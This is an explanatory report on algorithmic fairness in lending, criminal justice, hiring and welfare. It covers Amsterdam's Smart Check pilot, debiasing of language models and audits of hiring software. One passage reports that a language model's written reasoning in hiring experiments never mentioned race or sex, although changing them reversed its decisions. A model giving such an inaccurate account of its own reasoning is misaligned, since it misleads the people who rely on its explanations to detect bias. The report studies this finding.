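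The lender could fix its threshold if it had kept the applications it rejected. It would see that it had approved 80% of applicants from B above 650 and 30% of those below, and could weight the borrowers in its file by 1/0.8 = 1.25 if they were above 650 and by 1/0.3 = 3.33 if they were below. The weighted file has 600 good borrowers above 650 and 400 below, which gives the true figure of 60%. This works only if approval was unrelated to repayment among people with the same recorded characteristics. The same assumption is very doubtful for judges. Police also keep no file on the people they did not stop, so they would need outside data on the population, such as the census data that Kallus and Zhou used.

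### Searching among equally accurate models

A company can also train many models, keep those that are accurate enough and use the one with the smallest gap between groups, without using weights or separate thresholds. This relies on *model multiplicity*, which means that models trained on the same data can be equally accurate but make different decisions about some people. They can differ because training involves chance, for example in which records a developer holds back for testing.

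American companies have a legal reason to look for alternatives that produce smaller gaps between groups. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. Even if a company shows that the practice serves a business need, it can lose to a challenger who identifies an alternative that meets the same need with a smaller gap. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), the straightforward ways of finding such an alternative require the company's model or much of its training data, which makes the search far easier for the company than for an outsider.

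Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that, when base rates differ, accuracy and equal selection rates are incompatible only for models that are already extremely accurate. This narrows an objection that companies may raise to equalizing selection rates. Suppose the court in the earlier example, where 40% of A and 20% of B had a new arrest, values its model by the share of rearrested people it flags minus the share of other people it flags. By the theorem, equal selection rates are compatible with any value up to 86%. The court's model scores only 80% − 23% = 57%, so some set of decisions is just as useful by this measure and flags both groups at the same rate. A real model may be unable to find those decisions, because the proof uses knowledge of who will be arrested.

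Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. With full information, however, a company could efficiently get as close to that model as it liked.

The gains in their experiments were modest. They trained 100 models at a time to predict which people in a US census dataset earned more than $50,000, and chose the one with the smallest gap on held-back data. On new data, the chosen model's gap was 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points below the average, depending on the type of model. Accuracy fell a little for some types and rose for others. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already small, the search made no significant difference.

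Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, worked out when a company can reasonably stop. Training another model is worthwhile as long as

expected reduction in the gap × value of each point of reduction > cost of training

The company can't know the expected reduction, but the method uses the models trained so far to calculate a figure it is unlikely to exceed. In tests on income, employment and mortgage data, the selection gap often differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst of thousands of models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five points. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point.

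The 20-point spread overstates the method's power because it compares extremes, whereas a company starts from a typical model. Hays and colleagues also used samples of only 3,000 people. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records, and models trained on that much data should differ less from one another.

Multiplicity also makes it hard for a lender to explain to a rejected applicant why it didn't use an equally accurate model that would have approved the loan. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes this apparent arbitrariness as the other main theme of research on multiplicity, and *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) derives the probability that a person's result would change from one equally accurate model to another. Choosing the model with the smallest gap at least gives the lender a reason it can state.

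Choosing the fairest of many models does not change the label they are trained to predict, so all the candidates share any fault in that label. A hospital that trained a thousand models to predict patients' costs and chose the fairest would still be ranking patients by cost.

### Correcting a language model

An employer that uses a language model over the internet usually can't change the model's training or internal workings. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) therefore describes instructions in the prompt as one of the few corrections available. The employer can also remove names from CVs, and the study's filter caught every Japanese name in its tests.

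Instructing a model to hire fairly is less reliable than simple tests suggest. Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions in hiring experiments, ranging from a short reminder of the law to detailed principles of fair hiring. In simple tests, all the open models had racial gaps in interview rates of less than two percentage points. When realistic details about a company were added to the prompts, with the same instructions, the gap for Mistral Small rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

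Asking those three models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The written reasons did not help identify the problem. In 63 cases, changing a candidate's race or sex reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

Removing names didn't solve the problem either, because models also favoured candidates who belonged to alumni groups of historically Black universities. A candidate's university can indicate things besides race, such as prestige, though Karvonen and Marks chose universities of broadly similar standing.

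Their alternative was to edit the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on texts that differ in the race or sex of the people described, and record the activations.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's. The result points in a direction, *u*, along which the model represents the difference.
3. Find the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups' average positions along *u*.
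4. Whenever the model reads a CV, move its activations, *v*, to that midpoint:

*v′* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

If texts about white people average 3 along this direction and texts about Black people average 1, the edit puts every CV at 2 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. Karvonen and Marks found the directions using invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real CVs. It reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than one, including when a university was the only clue to race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by half a point or less for two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

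This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for instructions, but the edit requires access to the model's internals, and the tests covered only two races and two sexes. The edit also assumes that the attribute should make no difference. A model edited to ignore religion could do worse on the question about the baseball cap and the hijab. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that erasing a concept is "not a fairness guarantee", because the attribute may be entangled with information the task needs and incomplete removal can give a false sense of protection.

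*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) addresses the shortage of sensitive data by using users' text profiles instead of recorded labels to find the directions to remove. Its edits reduced gaps in true positive rates on average across three models, but sometimes modestly reduced accuracy. Removing random directions had little effect, so the improvement did not come just from deleting information.

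Employers may also have to correct different biases as models change. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points, its 2024 model favoured Black applicants by 0.6 points and its 2026 model had no measurable racial gap. An adjustment that offset the 2023 model's bias would have increased the 2024 model's bias.

Biderman and colleagues argue that developers rely too much on such repairs to finished models and should study how bias develops during training. One of their examples is Google Photos, which labelled Black people as gorillas. After years of failed attempts to fix the error, Google turned off primate recognition.

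### Changing something other than the model

Replacing a faulty label can achieve more than any of these adjustments, as it did for the American health-care algorithm. Choosing a better label or the right statistical correction requires knowing how the data were produced. An organisation that publishes a dataset can help by documenting whom it covers, who is missing, and whether anyone has already corrected for distortions. In de Ree's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, Barteld Braaksma of Statistics Netherlands calls this documentation an important task for the agency.

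De Ree also describes two master's projects. Joosje Goedhart compared fairness formulas at the City of Amsterdam and concluded that they do not always work as promised, and that how much they reduce accuracy depends mainly on the quality of the original data. Tessa Cramwinckel asked specialists in the relevant fields to check the results of three algorithms on three datasets, and concluded that the specialists' feedback made the algorithms fairer. De Ree's article reports no figures for either project, so it is hard to judge how large the improvement was.

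The people a system makes decisions about may also notice faults that specialists miss. A Universal Credit claimant whose two pay days fell in the same assessment period could have explained the error with one bank statement.

An institution can also change what it does with a prediction, for example by offering high-risk defendants a lift to the hearing instead of jailing them. A developer cannot make that change alone, because it needs a budget and the judges' agreement.

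### The case for not predicting

Some critics want institutions to consider abandoning prediction. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that systems that make decisions about individuals by predicting their futures tend to fail by their developers' own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They want developers to have to show that such a system is justified. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns similar doubts into questions for developers about whether the task is legitimate for prediction and whether the data suit it.

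A prediction that a defendant will miss court doesn't show what would help them attend. Two defendants may each have a 30% chance of missing court, one because he forgets dates and the other because she has no childcare. A reminder would help only him, and jail would punish both for something that a cheaper measure might have prevented. If the court can afford to send everyone a reminder and offer childcare to anyone who asks, it doesn't need the score.

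The usual reply is that refusing to use a model leaves the old process in place, which may be worse. If St George's had never adopted Franglen's program, the selectors would have gone on marking down the same applicants, and Collier would have had no program in which to change two entries. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the health-care study, titled a 2019 article "Biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people". The school could have deleted the program's two penalties in minutes, while changing the selectors' habits would have taken much longer. But that advantage matters little if nobody outside the institution can inspect the program, or if the people with access keep quiet, as they did at St George's for years.

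An office that decides against using a model can keep the old process, rank people by published categories, such as families with children first, or draw lots. A lottery treats all groups equally, nobody can game it, and it produces data free of past selection, but it ignores need. In the health-care study, the 3% of patients whom the cost-based model ranked highest had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, and 14.1% of these patients were Black. A lottery for the same places would on average have reached 3% of the conditions, and about 12% of the winners would have been Black. So even the biased model did more for sick patients, and slightly more for Black patients, than a lottery would have. The case for refusing to predict is much stronger when a flag leads to jail or an investigation, because a person flagged by mistake is harmed and gets nothing in return.

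## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam's welfare office tested several of these methods in practice. It built a model called Smart Check to pick out applications for investigation, measured the model's bias, corrected that bias by reweighting, and tried the model on live applications. The city also gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the newsroom's tests itself and sent back the totals.

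### Earlier Dutch systems

Dutch welfare investigators can ask for bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes, sometimes unannounced. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Lighthouse Reports notes that it is still unclear how much the algorithm contributed. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that another fraud-detection system, SyRI, was unlawful (*Applied and Filtered*, 2026).

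From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model with 315 inputs, including age, sex and command of Dutch, to rank everyone on welfare. The city investigated people from the top 10%. It evaluated the model and found it only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Rotterdam put the model on hold in 2021 and later said it had found bias it could not remove.

According to its documents, Amsterdam aimed to investigate fewer applicants and reject a larger share of those it investigated, without bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

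### The model and its labels

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

score = constant + *f*₁(feature 1) + … + *f*₁₅(feature 15), converted to a number between 0 and 1

The model scored applicants on 15 features, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, along with obvious proxies such as postcode. A feature's effect on the score could follow a curve instead of rising at a fixed rate, and staff could look up how much each feature had added for a given applicant. The model flagged applicants who scored above 0.56.

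The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case had been "investigation-worthy". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found two problems with these data. The city admitted that staff applied the label subjectively, and more than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

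Because these were selective labels, reliable error rates would have required a random sample of applications. Weerts (2026) interviewed 14 data professionals for *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, and some said that inspectors see little point in random checks on people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong. The sample also has to be large. If 7% of applications deserve investigation, 1,000 random checks would find about 70, which is not many to divide between groups.

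### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city decided that wrongful investigations were the main harm and that groups should bear them equally. It therefore compared false positive shares, the percentage of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

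The choice mattered, as the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

The base rates can be calculated from the second and third rows. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group that was not investigation-worthy, which is 13.70 / 25.86 = 53% for Dutch applicants and 17.68 / 43.88 = 40% for non-Dutch applicants. The base rates are therefore about 47% and 60%. Both are far above 7%, so the figures must describe either a selected group of cases or a much looser standard than caseworkers normally used.

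As in the COMPAS dispute, whether the model was fair depends on the measure used. Among applicants whose applications had no problems, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely than Dutch applicants to be flagged, but flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often correct.

The city's measure also had a drawback that even a perfect correction would not have removed. If the non-Dutch false positive share had fallen to 13.70% with the same base rates, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would have been 13.70 / 40.3 = 34%, still well above the Dutch 26%. The same proportion of each group would have been wrongly investigated, but a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing wrong, so each of those would have faced a higher risk.

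All of this assumes the labels are correct. If staff were too quick to label non-Dutch cases as worth investigating, some of the flags counted as correct were also wrongful, and the real gap was larger.

### The correction

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

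The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which few institutions do before adopting a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had been investigation-worthy and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. It did not try to correct other gaps.

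The correction worked on the earlier applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and the Pulitzer Center reports that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. However, the correction didn't help men, and it increased the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city later told reporters that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children. When the city reran parts of the analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not reproduce all its figures exactly, though the results were much the same.

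The gap in false discovery rates also grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports considers this mathematically guaranteed, and argues that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which rules out closing all the gaps completely but not narrowing several at once.

The first model's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had cancelled about 35% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants by lot, so that it flagged both groups equally often. The gaps, in percentage points, would have changed as follows:

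| | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 2.7 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 |

A lottery shrinks three of the gaps, including the gap in false negative rates, which falls from about 15 points to 6. The fourth, the gap in false discovery rates, stays the same because a lottery removes correct and incorrect flags in proportion. The lottery would be a poor policy, since it discards correct flags and treats people differently by nationality. But the result means that the larger gap in false discovery rates came from Amsterdam's particular correction and was not inevitable.

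### The live pilot

Before the pilot, the city was confident in the model. Its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do. The entry still includes both claims, although it now lists the model as out of use.

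Nearly 1,600 applications went through Smart Check in a 2023 pilot, which the register dates from April to July and Lighthouse Reports from June to August. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Investigations increased, although Smart Check was mainly meant to reduce them, and the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed.

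Accounts conflict on what caseworkers did during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods, the model fully replaced the human screening. According to the register, staff checked applications after the model had flagged them, and other staff could refer applications it had not flagged. If the model did replace the first screening, the city could compare its performance only with that of caseworkers on earlier applications, which may have been easier or harder to judge.

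### Why the bias reversed

The threshold probably explains much of the increase in investigations. Suppose half of the training cases but only 7% of live applications were worth investigating, and each kind of application otherwise looked the same in both sets. The odds implied by a score then have to be multiplied by 0.07 / 0.93 ≈ 0.075 to suit live applications. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44 ≈ 1.27, which become 1.27 × 0.075 ≈ 0.096, or a chance of about 9%. An official who read 0.56 as "more likely than not" would have been sending people to investigators on that 9% chance. For the chance to be 56%, the threshold would have had to be about 0.94.

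Raising the threshold would have been easy, as Lighthouse Reports points out, but a low threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

A change in the applicants might explain the reversals. If the link between nationality and label was weaker among people who applied in 2023 than in the training data, the reweighting would have lowered the scores of non-Western applicants too far. The earlier test used applications from a period that included pandemic lockdowns, so some change would not be surprising. This explanation fits the reversal by nationality but is less convincing for sex, which the city did not reweight and where the gap went from 14% against men to 22% against women.

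The labels may also have contributed. A flag counted as wrongful when staff looked into the application and found no reason to investigate. If staff tended to give Dutch applicants and women the benefit of the doubt, those groups would seem to get more wrongful flags whether a model or a person did the first screening. This would explain why the pilot had the same pattern as the old human process. It can't be the whole explanation, because experts also judged the first model's flags, and in that test the pattern was reversed.

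Some of the reversal could be chance. Suppose half the pilot's applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, or about 80 men and 98 women. If there were no real difference between the sexes, a gap at least that big would still appear about one time in six. If the rates were instead 25% for men and 30.5% for women, a gap at least as big as that one would appear by chance only about one time in seventy. The city also compared several pairs of groups, which made it more likely that at least one gap would arise by chance.

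The published results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. A longer pilot with a higher threshold and some randomly chosen investigations could have provided the evidence, but it would have meant investigating more people who had done nothing wrong.

### The decision to stop

Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods dates the city's announcement that it would end the project to late November 2023, but *The Limits of Ethical AI*, its summary of the investigation, gives autumn 2024. The earlier date is right. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot, and the register gives September 2023 as the algorithm's end date. The reporting began in early 2023, and the summary places the decision nearly a year later, so "2024" is probably a mistake.

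Groot Wassink later said that a pilot with a heavily biased algorithm would have been very hard for him to justify. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, concluded that starting with one of the most complicated systems had perhaps been a mistake, and said that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

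The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, had opposed the project long before it had results. The city first presented its plan to the Council in autumn 2021, and the Council's objections led the city to use fewer features and drop age. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes this as "valuable input". But in March 2022 the Council asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

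The arithmetic supports the Council's worry. If 3% of applications were fraudulent, and a model caught 60% of those and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, about 84% of the applications it flagged would not be fraudulent. The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud and can leave people in debt if nobody corrects them early.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the problems could not be fixed. He warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off without anyone noticing, and that correcting for them could leave a smaller group worse off. The results for parents suggest that he was right to worry about groups the city had not considered. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, objected that questions such as what counts as bias were political,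 and that the council had learned of the project only when the pilot was about to start. She also asked what else the money could have paid for. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that stopping it meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. This criticism is fair, because the city has since repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process. It is a weaker argument for keeping Smart Check, which had the same kind of bias as the caseworkers in the pilot and led to more investigations. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of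 the Participation Council, criticised both the model and the existing process, which she said recipients had always considered discriminatory.

### Developments since

In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in the Dutch government and for agencies to stop using them immediately (van Trigt, 2026, in *Amnesty International*). That October, journalists revealed that an internal analysis at UWV, the national employee benefits agency, had found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had had the analysis since the previous December, according to *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The gap in fines does not by itself establish its cause, but a ban on algorithms would not remove prejudice from decisions that officials make themselves.

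De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam should instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. The national childcare benefits agency has used a similar approach since 2022, when it began using an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay large sums and offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024, most of them identified by the algorithm. But Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the agency was still using the algorithm and had not entered it in the public register, despite criticism from the national Court of Audit. In 2025 the auditors had found that agency staff who investigate misuse could read the advisers' notes, so parents who accepted help might have been giving information to the fraud team.

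## Auditing deployed systems and the legal standard

Amsterdam tested Smart Check again on live applications and found that the model's bias had reversed. Few organisations retest their models in live use, and fewer publish the results. An audit's findings depend on who carries it out, what they can see and which comparison they make. Finding a difference between groups does not settle whether it is unlawful, and American officials now disagree sharply about that.

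### Who audits and what they can see

Vadlamani and colleagues sort auditors by their access to the system. A company's own staff can usually read the code, the training data and the model's inner workings. Auditors the company hires tend to get documents and supervised testing, and regulators get at least that much. Researchers, campaigners and users can mostly only submit cases and look at the results.

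Internal auditors know where to look for problems, but their employer decides what happens to the findings. Job applicants suing the software company Workday for discrimination asked for the bias-testing data for its hiring tools, and a judge refused in May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The ruling gives companies a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers, which may encourage more testing but will let outsiders see less of it.

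Commissioned auditors are more independent than in-house auditors, though the client still pays them and sets the scope. Outside auditors are free to publish what they like but often lack access to the data. The study of the American health-care algorithm was a rare case in which outside auditors had that access.

### Two basic tests

One test compares outcomes between groups. The auditor needs a record of the decisions and of each person's group, but doesn't need access to the model. ProPublica tested COMPAS this way.

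In the other test, the auditor changes one attribute of a case and runs the case again, as Collier did at St George's. The auditor needs a way to submit cases but doesn't need to know the race or sex of real applicants.

The two tests can disagree. If a model doesn't have sex as an input, switching the sex on an application doesn't change the result, so the model passes the second test even if it penalises the word "women's". To find that penalty, the auditor has to suspect the word and change it too. A comparison of outcomes could reveal a gap between men and women without anyone guessing its cause, but it would not identify which applicants lost an interview because of the penalty.

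Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, offers a tool for identifying them. For each applicant, it calculates

shift = actual score − score with protected attributes and their known proxies set to the favoured group's values

Suppose applicants need a score of 70 to get an interview. One applicant scores 66, which becomes 72 after the change, and another scores 40, which becomes 46. The shift is −6 for both, but only the first applicant lost an interview because of it, so the tool flags only that case. An employer that fails an audit could use these flags to decide which rejections to review.

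In Barach's test on US census data, with a high income standing in for a successful application, reviewing the 5% of decisions it flagged found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when cases were selected by group membership. But Barach counts people as harmed if the same change of attributes reverses their result, so the test partly measures the tool against its own criterion. Barach also misses any proxy that isn't on its list. Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups considerably but didn't close it, because features that Barach had classed as merit also carried information about group.

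### The four-fifths rule

For hiring, the usual American measure of group outcomes is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of *adverse impact*, the regulators' term for a substantial disadvantage to a group. Auditors commonly also require the difference to be statistically significant. With selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂, group sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, and a selection rate of *p* for the two groups together, they calculate

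*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

and look for a value of at least 1.96, ignoring the sign. Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 white applicants and 14 of 30 Black applicants. The rates are 60% and 47%, so the ratio is 0.78, which fails the rule. But *z* is only 1.3, and a difference that big could easily be chance. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, *z* would be 4.1.

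The ratio is a crude measure. If an employer advances 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.84 and the employer passes, although it rejects people from the second group four times as often. At rates of 2% and 1.5%, the ratio is 0.75 and the employer fails, although the rates differ by only half a percentage point.

### One vendor and 1,746 positions

The largest outside audit of hiring software so far used this measure. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Their agreement with pymetrics did not allow the company to edit or veto the research.

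The screening works as follows:

1. An applicant plays 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism.
2. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database.
3. The model gives the applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, it recommends 58.2% of the applicants for a position.
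4. The employer decides whom to interview. Positions receive 2,404 applications on average, so Bommasani and colleagues think employers are very likely to reject anyone without a recommendation.

The label therefore records how closely an applicant resembles people who already have the job. It is a good label only if the employer chose its examples well and the games measure something the job requires.

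pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built. In a study that it paid for, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Its own researchers later reported no adverse impact across all applications together. Bommasani and colleagues confirmed that result, then repeated the test separately for each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race:

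| | Selection rate overall | Impact ratio overall | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.62% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.32% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |

Every group passed the four-fifths rule overall, but 82 of the 772 positions had adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants (39,986), and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, the affected positions received 14.74% of applications (115,317).

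Testing hundreds of positions would produce some failures by chance. For Black applicants, 136 positions fail before correcting for this and 82 fail after. The correction is designed so that, on average, no more than 5% of flagged positions are false alarms, or about four of the 82.

If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as the most selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications. The average gap was therefore 29 percentage points.

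An overall average can hide gaps of this size. Suppose a vendor screens for two jobs, and 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply. For a warehouse job, it recommends 70% of the 800 applicants from each group. For a finance job, it recommends 20% of the 200 Black applicants and 50% of the 200 white ones. Overall, it recommends 60% of Black applicants and 66% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.91, but the ratio for the finance job is 0.4.

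Combining jobs into occupations wasn't enough to reveal the problem either. The combined ratio fell below 0.8 in only one occupational group, architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

The Berkeley admissions figures showed the opposite pattern, with an overall gap between men and women that vanished within departments. So the detailed comparison doesn't always make the organisation look worse. It is the right one here because applicants compete for a particular job, and adverse impact is measured job by job under American guidelines.

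The study does not establish why the debiasing failed at these positions. Perhaps pymetrics checked its models on people who differed from those who later applied. A model can treat groups equally in one set of people and unequally in another, as Kallus and Zhou showed with the New York police data. The commissioned study inspected how pymetrics trained a few models, so it could not have detected a problem that arose only when people applied.

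Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from collecting it, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected people and positions. They are probably right about the counts, but the true percentages could be higher or lower, because people who state their race may differ from those who don't. The data end in 2022, when another company bought pymetrics, and cover only that vendor, whose games may behave differently from software that reads CVs. The researchers also had no measure of job performance, so they couldn't test whether the scores were valid.

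### The same people rejected repeatedly

The records also include people whom pymetrics assessed for several employers. Among those who applied to four positions, pymetrics recommended against 10% for every position, compared with 4% among those who applied to ten.

As a rough comparison, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, someone who applied to four positions would have a 3% chance (0.418⁴) of being rejected from all four. For ten positions, the chance would be about 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate and also found far more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce.

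Different employers shared 42 of the models, so an applicant could receive the same score twice while believing that two companies had assessed them separately. More often, the models differed but used the same game results, which pymetrics kept for 330 days, so someone who played badly one afternoon could have those results used by every client they applied to during that time.

Applying for more jobs lowers an applicant's risk of being rejected everywhere. When 495 models scored 939 randomly chosen applicants, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But people don't apply for every job. When the simulation limited applicants to positions connected to the ones they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

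Bommasani and colleagues suggest that this pattern of repeated rejection may be distinctive of centralised algorithms. They compare the algorithms with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejection was no more common in the experiment than it would be if the companies had decided independently. But the experimenters had designed the CVs to be equally appealing, which removed most of what employers would normally agree about. With real applicants, careful human interviewers would also tend to reject the same weak candidate. The comparison therefore makes the algorithms look more unusual than they may be.

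Whether repeated rejection is unfair depends mainly on whether the games predict job performance, which nobody could test. If they do, the rejected applicants may have been poor candidates for all those jobs. If they don't, one arbitrary result shut people out of many jobs at once, and discrimination law offers no remedy unless the pattern of rejections follows race, sex or another protected attribute.

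### New York City's audit law

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates to have an independent auditor test it each year, publish the impact ratios by sex and race, and tell candidates about the tool. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't require a tool to pass the four-fifths rule, and the audits don't have to cover age or disability.

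Employers also have considerable freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a human conclusion. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score along with everything else may not need an audit.

In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers called the absence of these documents "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or has decided that it is exempt.

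The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a review published in December 2025. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department relied on complaints and had received two in about two years, which is unsurprising because applicants seldom know that software has scored them. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls.

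Better enforcement would not have exposed the gaps at pymetrics. The city's guidance lets a vendor combine data from several employers, and its worked example appears to pool all the data in one calculation. Using that method, pymetrics could have published a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators require a separate calculation for each position. This would be an inexpensive improvement for positions with enough applicants, though small employers would still get noisy results.

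### The three steps of disparate impact law

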